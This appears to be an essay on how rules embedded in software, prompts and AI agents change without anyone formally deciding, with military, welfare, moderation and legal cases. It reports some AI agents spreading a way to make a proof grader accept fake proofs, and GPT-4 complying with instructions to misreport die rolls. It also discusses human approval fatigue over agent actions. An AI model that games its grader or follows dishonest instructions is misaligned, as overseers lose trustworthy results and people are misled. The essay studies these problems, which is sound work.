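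The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase sets no minimum time or number of checks. The directive also covers only weapons, so software that just proposes targets for an officer to approve probably falls outside it. Another gap, according to Hudson, is that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike causes grave civilian harm.

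### A school recorded as a military site

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon review. The headline mentions only AI, but officials involved in the review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released the review, so these findings rest on what officials told reporters.

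The target record was years out of date. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the same findings, the military had once classified the site as a military facility. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. US intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database.

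Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. As in the Australian job-seeker case, people seem to have assumed that somebody or something else was checking. The organizational scholar Scott Snook described similar gaps between units in a 1994 friendly-fire shootdown.

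Of the military cases, this one comes closest to drift. The duty to verify a target stayed the same, and no one is reported to have decided that an old database entry was enough. But this strike relied on one, even though the building had changed, and Maven did not make the check that staff expected. The staff cuts, however, were deliberate, and Erfan reports that they had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians. The causes listed in the reported findings include stale data, but no threshold or other software setting.

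The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility for the strike. More automated checking could catch another record like Minab's if the software can read the system where an analyst noted the change, and if a named person has to resolve the discrepancy before anyone approves the target.

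## What changes when the rule is an instruction to a language model or agent?

Suppose the invented benefits agency replaces its scoring system with a language model and instructs it to refer a claim to an investigator "where there is reasonable suspicion" of fraud. The software now contains the written rule word for word. Nobody had to choose a threshold, so an auditor has no number to look up. But the agency still investigates some claims and not others, so it has an effective rule. That rule depends on how the model's training leads it to interpret "reasonable suspicion" and on the tools the model can use. A model that can check bank records will find grounds for suspicion that a model with only the claim form would miss.

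Content moderation researchers call this approach "policy-as-prompt". Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, contrast it with the older method, in which people label many posts according to a policy and a classifier learns from the labels. With a prompt, a platform gives the policy text directly to the model and can change its practice by editing a sentence. That saves a lot of work, but the prompt has to convey the whole policy by itself. With the older method, the labels also recorded how the organization had interpreted its policy, and one annotator's odd reading mattered little among thousands of examples.

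The organization also writes only some of the instructions the model receives. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes "prompt stacks", in which the instructions of the model's developer have the highest priority, then those of the company building a product on the model, then the user's. A forum's moderators can write a strict rule, but it should take effect only where it agrees with the higher-priority instructions, which they didn't write. Neumann and colleagues also expect communities to reword their guidelines to suit what a model can apply.

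An auditor can still measure the agency's flag rate and precision. It is harder to find out why they changed, because the cause could be the prompt, the model or the way the two interact.

### Small changes to a prompt

Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested how much a policy's wording affects a model's answers. They wrote the same policy in several styles and asked a small language model to apply each version to 2,115 requests that people had typed to create playlists, sorting them into categories such as hate or self-harm. A version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and a wordy version was the least. A version with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, yet the model gave different answers to some of the same requests. Editing the policy's text therefore caused predictive churn, as retraining a model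 can.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models that choose the better of two answers to a question. One prompt told the model it was an impartial judge, and the other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and gave step-by-step instructions. In 5 of 20 cases, the answer that won most of the trials under one prompt lost under the other. The sample is small, and the step-by-step instructions may have changed more than just the prompt's wording.

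*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports a more careful test. Language models read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then judged whether those actions were safe. The researchers first ran identical prompts several times to see how often the verdict changed by chance. They then rewrote the policy in ways that three human annotators agreed preserved its meaning, such as moving all the exceptions to the front. They also tried softening "must not" to "should avoid" and making the whole policy more lenient.

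| Model | Same prompt, run again | Exceptions moved to the front | "Must not" becomes "should avoid" | Whole policy made lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | −2.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 1.2% | 59.0% |

The figures are shares of verdicts that changed. The third and fourth columns show changes beyond what chance would produce, so a negative number means fewer verdicts changed than when the researchers reran the same prompt.

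Weng and colleagues conclude that the models respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. This holds for the smaller edits, but not for the one in the last column. Making the whole policy lenient changed many times more verdicts than moving the exceptions did, almost all of them from unsafe to safe, so the models clearly do respond to the policy's meaning. Among the smaller edits, moving the exceptions changed more verdicts than softening "must not" to "should avoid" in all four of the smaller models. A lawyer would call the softer wording a change of rule and the moved exceptions formatting, and would probably ask to approve only the change in wording.

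The researchers had deliberately included many ambiguous cases, but rewording also changed between 2.7% and 6.5% of the smaller models' verdicts on clear ones. The rate for benefit claims could be quite different. But with 100,000 claims a year, even a 1% rate would change the decisions for 1,000 people.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the test, changed its verdict no more often when the prompt was altered without changing its meaning than when the same prompt was repeated, so better models may largely solve this problem. Its verdict still changed about one time in sixteen when the prompt was identical, whereas comparing a stored score with a fixed threshold always gives the same result.

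Even record-keeping can affect the verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and notes about a review committee to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of that is chance variation, but an agency that pasted its change log into the prompt might make its rule stricter. Palla and colleagues note that documenting every comma is a burden, but one left out of the log may have changed some outcomes.

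### A new model under the same prompt

Replacing the model can change verdicts more than rewording the prompt does. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had a language model judge 300 conversations twice, with a modified prompt the second time. The two verdicts matched in 275 of the 299 conversations with valid verdicts, or 92%. Other models agreed with the first model on only 77% to 90% of the conversations. But the test covered only one prompt change, and models from different companies probably differ more than versions of one company's model.

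*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models every two weeks by asking them to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and recorded which pages each model refused. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages on average, and its successor GPT-5 refused 1.2%. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 would refuse less.

Most of that apparent loosening may come from GPT-5 refusing fewer texts because of their length, with little change in the standard for sensitive content. GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%. Dai and colleagues doubt that the stated reasons are reliable, since GPT-4.1 repeated many longer pages without trouble, but this explanation requires the reasons to be only roughly right.

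Some changes came unannounced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. A school that used GPT-4.1 to help students with current affairs could have started term with a noticeably stricter rule than it had two weeks earlier, without changing its prompt. The researchers mention the war in Gaza as a possible reason, but they don't know the cause. Each topic has only about ten pages, so the rise may amount to four pages.

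A single test can also mislead because a model may respond differently to the same prompt each time. When refusals on abortion rose in September, Dai and colleagues ran some of the prompts 100 more times. GPT-4.1 refused the page on the history of abortion every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. But it refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular test. An organization that checks each case once after an update can't easily tell whether the standard changed or a borderline case got a different answer by chance.

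For a customer, an unannounced model update falls between drift and a hidden decision, and it leaves the customer's prompt unchanged.

### Setting a goal instead of writing a rule

People can also instruct a machine by giving it an objective and leaving the method open. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects the instructions people give. Participants privately watched ten die rolls and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it. The range in the last row below comes from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the experiments, *Delegation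 to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

| Who reports | What the participant specifies | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each number | 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | One of three sets of past reports | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

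The first experiment randomly assigned people to these conditions. In the second, participants in the machine conditions could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar to those in the first experiment.

The researchers' explanation is that people want the money but don't want to see themselves as cheats. To cheat through explicit rules, participants had to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6", which is plainly telling the machine to lie. Participants who turned a dial toward profit didn't have to mention lying. They could leave the machine to work out how to make more money and tell themselves they hadn't asked for any particular method. But delegation seems to have an effect even without this ambiguity, because honesty also fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

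The lowest figure partly reflects how the study counted honest people. With the dial, only people who chose the extreme setting, "maximize accuracy", counted as honest. Someone who set it one notch away counted as partly cheating, though they might have been hedging without expecting a false report. Köbis and colleagues also compared the numbers reported in each condition, and their main findings held. They got similar results with different labels on the dial.

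An organization can set such goals without changing its written rule. The written rule for the die rolls was to report the number observed, but the dial changed the effective rule without anyone having to state the new one. The naviHealth targets described earlier were similar, since the documents reportedly specified how close case managers had to come to the predicted stay, but not how to do it. A manager who tells an AI agent to "reduce claim costs by 5%" specifies even less about the method. If the agent starts rejecting borderline claims, it is hard to say whether the manager chose that.

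Instructions in ordinary language don't seem to have this effect by themselves. In a third study, participants wrote free-text instructions for a language model and for a human assistant. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a similar experiment on taxes, Köbis and colleagues report that people intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. A prompt that spells out what to do seems to work much like a written rule, and the risk comes from prompts that give only the desired result.

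Human assistants and machines differed more in how they responded to dishonest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible in the die-roll task, human assistants complied 42% of the time, even though they could earn a bonus for complying, while GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. A manager who wants clerks to apply a harsher standard may therefore meet resistance, which can bring the new standard into the open. That check is less likely with a machine. The models in the study are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

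The researchers added warnings to try to stop the machines from misreporting die rolls. General reminders about fairness and integrity helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting, attached to the participant's own instruction. In practice, someone would have to state the rule for each task, and people can avoid doing that by setting a vague goal. Köbis and colleagues recommend against interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

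### Approving what an agent does

Agents are language models that can take actions such as running commands or sending messages, which also raises the question of how much they may do without asking. Many organizations would require a person to approve anything risky. The effect of that rule depends on how people use the approval button, and they use it differently as they get used to the agent.

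Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, by default asked for approval before each action. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

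Anthropic interprets the rise as "a steady accumulation of trust", in a passage reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). That is plausible, since a developer who has watched an agent do hundreds of tasks well has good reason to check it less. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead. Part of the rise could also come from users changing a default that never suited them, or from differences in who keeps using the agent, since people who reach 750 sessions may have been more relaxed about approvals from the start.

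A more worrying explanation is that people stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they can be critical when something looks worth reading. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

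The company also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people at work are probably more careful. Still, fatigue or habit can explain a drop within a single session more easily than trust earned over months can.

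Both interpretations may be correct for different people, and an organization can't tell which applies from the approval rate alone. A team whose policy requires a developer to review every command would have the same 97% approval rate whether or not its developers read the requests.

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier blocks some actions and allows the rest. In the company's experiment, the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, but the gap is large, and the change may well have made many users safer.

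It also moved control of a rule from customers to their supplier. Teams that had relied on the old default to carry out their policy of human review got a different practice unless an administrator had fixed the setting. Anthropic published its reasons, notified users and at first left larger corporate customers on the old default. But what an agent may do without asking now depends partly on a classifier that the supplier can update. Auto mode also ignores a user's broadest permission rules without altering the settings file that contains them, so someone who audited only the file would not see that the effective rule is stricter.

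### When agents copy each other

Organizations increasingly use many agents that share work, which creates another way for a standard to change. If one of the benefits agency's agents started closing difficult claims without reading them, and the others could see its work, the practice might spread through the office within hours. Every agent's prompt would still include the instruction to read each claim. Nobody would have chosen the new standard, so this would be drift in the strict sense.

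One case study followed a cheat that arose among 100 agents working on proofs. According to tbreak, a technology site, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a way to make the automatic grader accept fake proofs. The trick spread through a shared library of methods and helped the group clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no means of enforcement and couldn't stop the practice. So not every agent went along with the cheat, and the objections left a record that a supervisor could have read.

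The evidence from real incidents is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which bad behavior seemed to spread between agents through a message board. The agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may only have encouraged what they were doing anyway.

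### Evidence from workplaces

Most of the evidence on prompts and agents comes from experiments. Anthropic's usage data and the Wikipedia tests by Dai and colleagues cover products in everyday use, but neither follows one organization's rule before and after a change of prompt or model. Researchers therefore still largely have to infer how often such changes affect claimants, patients or employees.

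In an article summarized by Shadow AI Watch, University of Auckland researchers describe how an office's standards might change. A manager uses a language model to write performance feedback, and the result is smooth and professional. Other managers do the same, and the model's style gradually becomes the standard for good feedback, although nobody has revised the appraisal policy. The researchers call this "value drift" and suggest asking whether AI is making decisions better or just smoother.

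This argument describes a plausible mechanism and is not based on measurement. Feedback varied a great deal when managers wrote it alone, so an employee with a careless manager might gain from the new standard. Employees are more likely to lose out if their manager used to notice things that don't fit a polished paragraph.

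## Does somebody always decide, and would rules drift without software?

There are two serious objections to the idea that delegating to software lets rules change without a decision. One is that somebody always decides, and blaming the system protects whoever chose its settings. The other is that standards slip just as much when people apply them, so software gets the blame for an ordinary weakness of organizations.

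### Poland's secret proportions

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job offices used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. People in profile I mainly got help finding vacancies. Those in profile II could apply for training, subsidized jobs and most other kinds of help, and those in profile III got almost nothing. Under the statute, help should be "appropriate" to a person's "needs". A ministerial regulation listed fifteen factors to consider, such as commitment to looking for work, but didn't specify how much each should count.

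The program replaced these factors with 24 questions. It gave points for the answers, weighted and added them, and compared the totals with fixed thresholds. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared this formula with the law and traced who had written it. They found an internal report in which the labour ministry set a target of 60% of unemployed people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. Nobody had studied whether people's needs divided that way. The ministry tested versions of the formula on pilot data until the groups were about the size it wanted. In 2015, after the law had passed, it quietly changed the target to 70% in profile II and 15% in each of the others. It expected this change to affect the classification of hundreds of thousands of people.

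In this case the ministry kept its discretion, although Bovens and Zouridis had argued that automation moves discretion to system designers. Ministry officials and staff from eight job offices agreed on the questions and points in what participants called "brainstorming" and "disputes". They had a first version in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law. A statistician joined later, with the narrow task of refining the questionnaire and making the formula produce the chosen proportions.

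Some participants saw the formula as a way around laws they could not change. Registering as unemployed gives Poles free public health insurance, and the ministry had tried and failed to end that link. The questionnaire then treated registering for insurance as a sign that someone was less employable. It also counted willingness to work without a contract in a person's favour, although the Labour Code requires employers to put job terms in writing.

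Case workers had the final say, but in the first six months they accepted 99.4% of the program's classifications, according to ministry data in Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* Nearly a third of the offices changed no classifications.

### "The system did it"

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies calls arrangements like this "accountability sinks". An organization hands decisions to a rule book or standard procedures, and when something goes wrong, nobody can identify the source of the mistake. The investor Tunguz, who quotes the book in a blog post, gives the example of an airline agent who says the computer won't allow a change of flight. The agent's manager and the manager's manager say the same, and all three may be telling the truth.

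Davies argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. By that test, a Polish case worker was accountable for accepting a bad classification, but only the ministry was accountable for the proportions. The ministry kept the formula secret, so an unemployed person could not know there was a target to object to. Calling such a change "drift" would help the ministry by making its choice look accidental.

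Many of the best-documented changes elsewhere fit this objection too. British police chiefs deliberately restored the old face-matching threshold, and the Israeli military leadership deliberately raised the limit on civilian deaths in October 2023. But documented cases are a biased sample, because decisions tend to leave memos that a court can order an agency to disclose or an employee can leak. Drift leaves no such memos, so it is probably more common than the record suggests.

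An organization can also choose a setting without choosing its consequences. The Polish ministry first aimed for shares of 20%, 60% and 20% across the three profiles, but HIIG, a Berlin research institute, gives the actual shares as 2%, 65% and 33%. It isn't clear which period these figures cover, but they are far from either of the ministry's targets. A third of unemployed people were in the profile that offered almost no help, although the ministry had never aimed for more than a fifth. The people in the pilot may have differed from those who registered later, and case workers sometimes adjusted the answers they entered to get the result they wanted. The ministry was responsible for the formula, but nobody seems to have chosen the final proportions.

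Nobody decides on other changes, such as the fall in precision when fraud becomes rarer at the invented benefits agency. It could be argued that a manager decided by choosing to install the system and never check it again. That may be a good reason to blame the manager, but neglecting a rule is different from choosing the one that results. The difference matters for the remedy. Requiring parliament's approval for changes to the formula would have exposed the Polish ministry's 2015 change. A similar requirement would not expose a change caused by a fall in fraud, because nobody would have a change to submit.

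### Worn seals at NASA

The best-known example for the second objection is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had seen gas erode O-rings on earlier flights.

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the "normalization of deviance" while studying why NASA kept launching the space shuttle despite signs of damage. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that the warnings were less clear at the time than in hindsight. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again. Eventually erosion became so frequent that it seemed normal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says that engineers also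 added a heat-resistant putty, and that each safe return made the risk seem more acceptable. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

NASA did this while following its procedures. Before each launch, a Flight Readiness Review examined the engineers' risk assessments at four levels, in adversarial meetings open to all. But the reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, and each finding that the erosion was acceptable helped justify the next. Software tolerances can add up in the same way when engineers compare each version only with the one before it. After the accident, NASA changed its managers, rules and tracking of problems, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from falling foam.

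Challenger is strong evidence that standards can drift without software, even among experts whose decisions get far more scrutiny than the settings in a benefits office. It also weakens the objection that somebody always decides, because officials approved every launch but nobody had decided how much O-ring erosion NASA should eventually tolerate.

### Helicopters in the no-fly zone

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook explains the accident partly by "practical drift", which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

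Leveson, Allen and Storey describe one such habit in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. Air traffic controllers on a radar plane normally passed each aircraft to a different controller when it entered the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Helicopters usually stayed near the edge of the zone, and the controllers had stopped handing them over, probably because two handovers for a short visit seemed inefficient. This worked until the helicopters flew deep into the zone. The controller responsible for the zone didn't know they were there, and the fighter pilots believed there were no friendly helicopters in it.

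Researchers disagree about how well practical drift explains the accident. Snook blamed the missed handover on a broken terminal that had separated the two controllers, but Leveson and colleagues point out that crews skipped the handover even when the controllers sat side by side. They also found no written procedure for handing over helicopters, so the crews may have been filling a gap in the rules. The safety researcher Peter Ladkin, in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025), calls Snook's causal analysis "hopeless". These criticisms concern the causes of one accident, but plenty of evidence remains that the crews' working practice had changed without an order.

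### When blue dots become rare

Laboratory experiments can show a standard shifting while other conditions are controlled. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This happened even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, participants counted fewer shades as blue.

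Two more experiments found the same effect in more complicated judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, participants saw threats in faces they had previously considered harmless. As unethical research proposals became rarer, people acting as an ethics committee rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

These results suggest that if fraud fell by half, an investigator reading claims by hand might start to find ordinary claims suspicious. Software with a fixed threshold wouldn't, so it can hold a category steady, which people find hard even when paid to do it. But software with a quota behaves much like Levari's participants, because its implied threshold falls as fraud becomes rarer.

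The direction of the human effect depends on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that most studies of visual search find the opposite, with people missing more targets when targets are rare, and that feedback on people's answers also matters. An airport screener might therefore become less suspicious and a fraud investigator more so, in both cases without anyone choosing to change the standard.

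If a hundred officials each become a little stricter or more lenient for their own reasons, many of the changes cancel out across the agency, while a vendor's software update affects every office on the same day. But people sometimes drift in the same direction, as did the participants who saw fewer blue dots and the ICE officers in New York, who became stricter before the agency changed its software.

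### Software as a record of trade-offs

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms' decisions can be easier to check than people's. To build a prediction system, an organization has to specify what it will predict, from which data, and how it will trade one goal against another. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the four want organizations to keep this information so that authorities can examine it if they suspect discrimination. A human official, by contrast, may be unable to explain a decision honestly, let alone repeat it under slightly different conditions.

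The same argument applies to rules that change over time. An auditor who has last year's model can run it on this year's claims, but can't ask officials to judge a claim exactly as they would have a year ago.

Poland provides evidence for this view. Before the reform, about 90% of unemployed people belonged to groups with legal priority for help, but in 2011 fewer than 13% received any. Staff in local offices therefore chose among them, using criteria that no outsider could read. The reform's formula assigned a number to every answer, so once Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur had it, they could show precisely where it departed from the law.

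But they had it only because of leaks and a lawsuit. The ministry refused to release the formula, arguing that unemployed people would manipulate their answers, until the Panoptykon Foundation, a watchdog group, won a court case in 2016. Even in 2020, a published article mistook this simple points system for AI. Kleinberg and his colleagues accept that storing the data can be expensive and that companies will resist disclosure. Their argument therefore holds only if outsiders can see the versions and settings. For example, the public can check the threshold on the Metropolitan Police's live cameras, but not the one on the national face-matching system.

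The argument is also weaker for language models, because an agency can write a prompt without stating how many honest claimants it is willing to investigate for each fraud it finds.

### The case for changing a threshold

Changing a threshold can change a rule, but so can keeping it fixed while the world changes. Levari and colleagues contrast categories that should expand when examples become rare with categories that should not. A shopper should start to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, but a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault when violent crime becomes rare.

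"Reasonable suspicion" could belong to either kind, depending on what it means. In the statistical model of the benefits agency, the odds that a claim with score $s$ is fraudulent are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,e^{2s-2},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of all claims that are fraudulent. If that share is 2%, a claim that scores exactly 2.0 has a 13% chance of being fraudulent. If fraud falls to 1%, the same score implies a chance of only 7%. The agency could respond by keeping the threshold, the level of suspicion or the number of investigations the same, as the table shows for 100,000 claims.

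| Fraud rate and what stays the same | Threshold | People investigated | Frauds found | Chance of fraud at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, the starting point | 2.00 | 3,230 | 1,000 | 13% |
| 1%, same threshold | 2.00 | 2,750 | 500 | 7% |
| 1%, same level of suspicion | 2.35 | 1,290 | 360 | 13% |
| 1%, same number of investigations | 1.92 | 3,230 | 530 | 6% |

If reasonable suspicion means at least a 13% chance of fraud, the agency has to raise its threshold to keep applying the same rule. A manager who leaves the threshold unchanged would investigate more than twice as many people as the rule allows. But if the legislature wanted the agency to find as much fraud as its staff could handle, raising the threshold would defeat that purpose. Which reading is right depends on what the law means, so data on fraud can't settle it.

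Written rules can also become outdated when nobody adjusts them. Leveson and colleagues found that when the mission over Iraq changed in 1991, commanders reorganized the task force but left its operations plan unchanged. The reorganization removed the person who coordinated the army and air force units, and nobody set up another way for them to coordinate. In Australia, the job-seeker software kept cancelling payments automatically after Parliament had given officials a choice.

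These are good reasons to let organizations change their settings, but they don't justify changing them in secret. An agency that published its 13% standard could raise or lower the threshold as often as the fraud rate required, and outsiders could check whether it was still applying the same rule. The Polish ministry could not have defended its change to 15–70–15 this way, because its proportions had never measured anyone's needs.

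### Evidence that could separate these views

Dated records of settings would help test the first objection, because they allow before-and-after comparisons like the one Hausman made for ICE's risk tool. If an agency's investigation rate changes while every setting and model version stays the same, the cause is more likely a change in the claims or in how staff respond to the scores.

Internal messages can show whether people knew what a setting would do. The Polish researchers had ministry reports that stated the target proportions, and one participant read out old e-mails that helped to date the first version of the formula. Australia's Robodebt inquiry traced how legal warnings disappeared from a proposal. Such evidence usually comes from a court case, a public inquiry or a leak, and it is more likely to reveal a hidden decision than to prove that nobody made one.

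Testing the second objection requires a comparison with offices that did not automate. Suppose offices with new software go from investigating 3% of claims to 6%, while similar offices without it go from 3% to 5%. The software would explain about one of the three percentage points, and the rest would probably have happened anyway. Without the second group, an observer could easily attribute all three points to the software.

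This comparison is the rarest kind of evidence because agencies tend to introduce a system everywhere at once. All Polish job offices used the profiling tool, so there were no offices without it to compare them with. Comparing the offices before and after they adopted the tool doesn't solve the problem, because the same reform also changed what help each group could receive.

To test whether rules would drift without software, an agency could introduce the software in randomly chosen offices first and compare them with the rest. The remaining offices would have no settings file from which to read the standard, so the agency could give officials in both groups the same test claims every few months and record which ones they would investigate.

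## When does the law treat a changed setting as a changed rule?

Poland's labour ministry changed its target proportions in 2015 without consulting parliament or the public. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US federal agency that wants to change a binding rule must usually publish the proposal, invite comments and issue a final rule that responds to them, a procedure called notice and comment. States have similar laws for their own agencies. The Act dates from 1946 and has no provision on whether a cut-off score in software is a rule.

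### Binding practical effect

The Act defines a rule as an "agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. A threshold that the invented benefits agency applies to every claim could easily fit that definition. But the Act exempts some rules from notice and comment, including rules of agency organization or procedure, interpretive rules that only clarify existing law, and policy statements that leave officials free to depart from them. The agency could try all three exemptions, calling its threshold a procedure for scheduling investigators' time, an interpretation of "reasonable suspicion", or a guideline that officials may depart from.

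Courts look past the label an agency gives its action and ask whether the action is binding in practice, meaning that officials treat it as settling cases. In *Velesaca v. Decker*, the federal judge Alvin Hellerstein (2020) cites a dispute over the Federal Communications Commission's schedule of fines. The commission claimed to have departed from the schedule in only 8 of more than 300 cases, and an appeals court treated it as a rule.

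By that standard, software that flags every claim above 2.0 is very binding. But an investigator can still close the file after five minutes, so the agency could argue that the threshold only determines which claims staff look at. A court would probably accept this argument more readily for a fraud flag than for a score that sets how much money someone receives.

### Nine hundred rules in Colorado

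In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argues that programmers make rules whenever they translate policy into code, whether they mean to or not. Her main example is the computer system that Colorado launched in September 2004 to decide who qualified for public benefits. State programmers wrote the eligibility rules into tables, which a vendor's software then applied. By April 2007, the programmers had entered more than 900 incorrect rules.

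One of these errors denied Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorized. Another cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems. Others wrongly granted benefits, such as food stamps for college students who worked too few hours to qualify. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, and caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around its mistakes.

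Citron argues that an agency can make a new rule without intending to, because courts infer rules from what agencies do, as in the case of the fines, and that a programmer's mistake can govern far more than 300 cases. The public couldn't comment on Colorado's coded rules because the state never published the code.

This is a good argument for publishing coded rules, but public comment couldn't have made most of Colorado's errors lawful, because the errors contradicted statutes the agency had no power to change. Publication would have helped mainly by exposing the mistakes. A legal aid lawyer who saw an income limit for cancer patients in a public notice would probably have objected within days.

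*The Automated Administrative State* (2020), by Citron and Ryan Calo, says that erroneous rules in benefits software came more often from mistakes or inattention than from deliberate choices. But a mistake can become a choice if an agency knows about it and leaves it in place. A newspaper reported the cancer rule in May 2005, and the correction came in March 2007.

Citron cited a decision that required notice and comment when an agency fundamentally changes how it interprets its own regulation, but the Supreme Court rejected that doctrine in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). The ruling weakens part of her case by making it easier for a federal agency to defend a new threshold as a new interpretation.

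### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for people with disabilities to have help at home with tasks such as eating and dressing. Until 2016, nurses used their judgment to decide how many hours a week each person needed. The state's Department of Human Services then adopted an algorithm that sorts people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours.

*Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the weekly hours of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, fell from 56 to 32 although his condition hadn't changed. He and the others who sued alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

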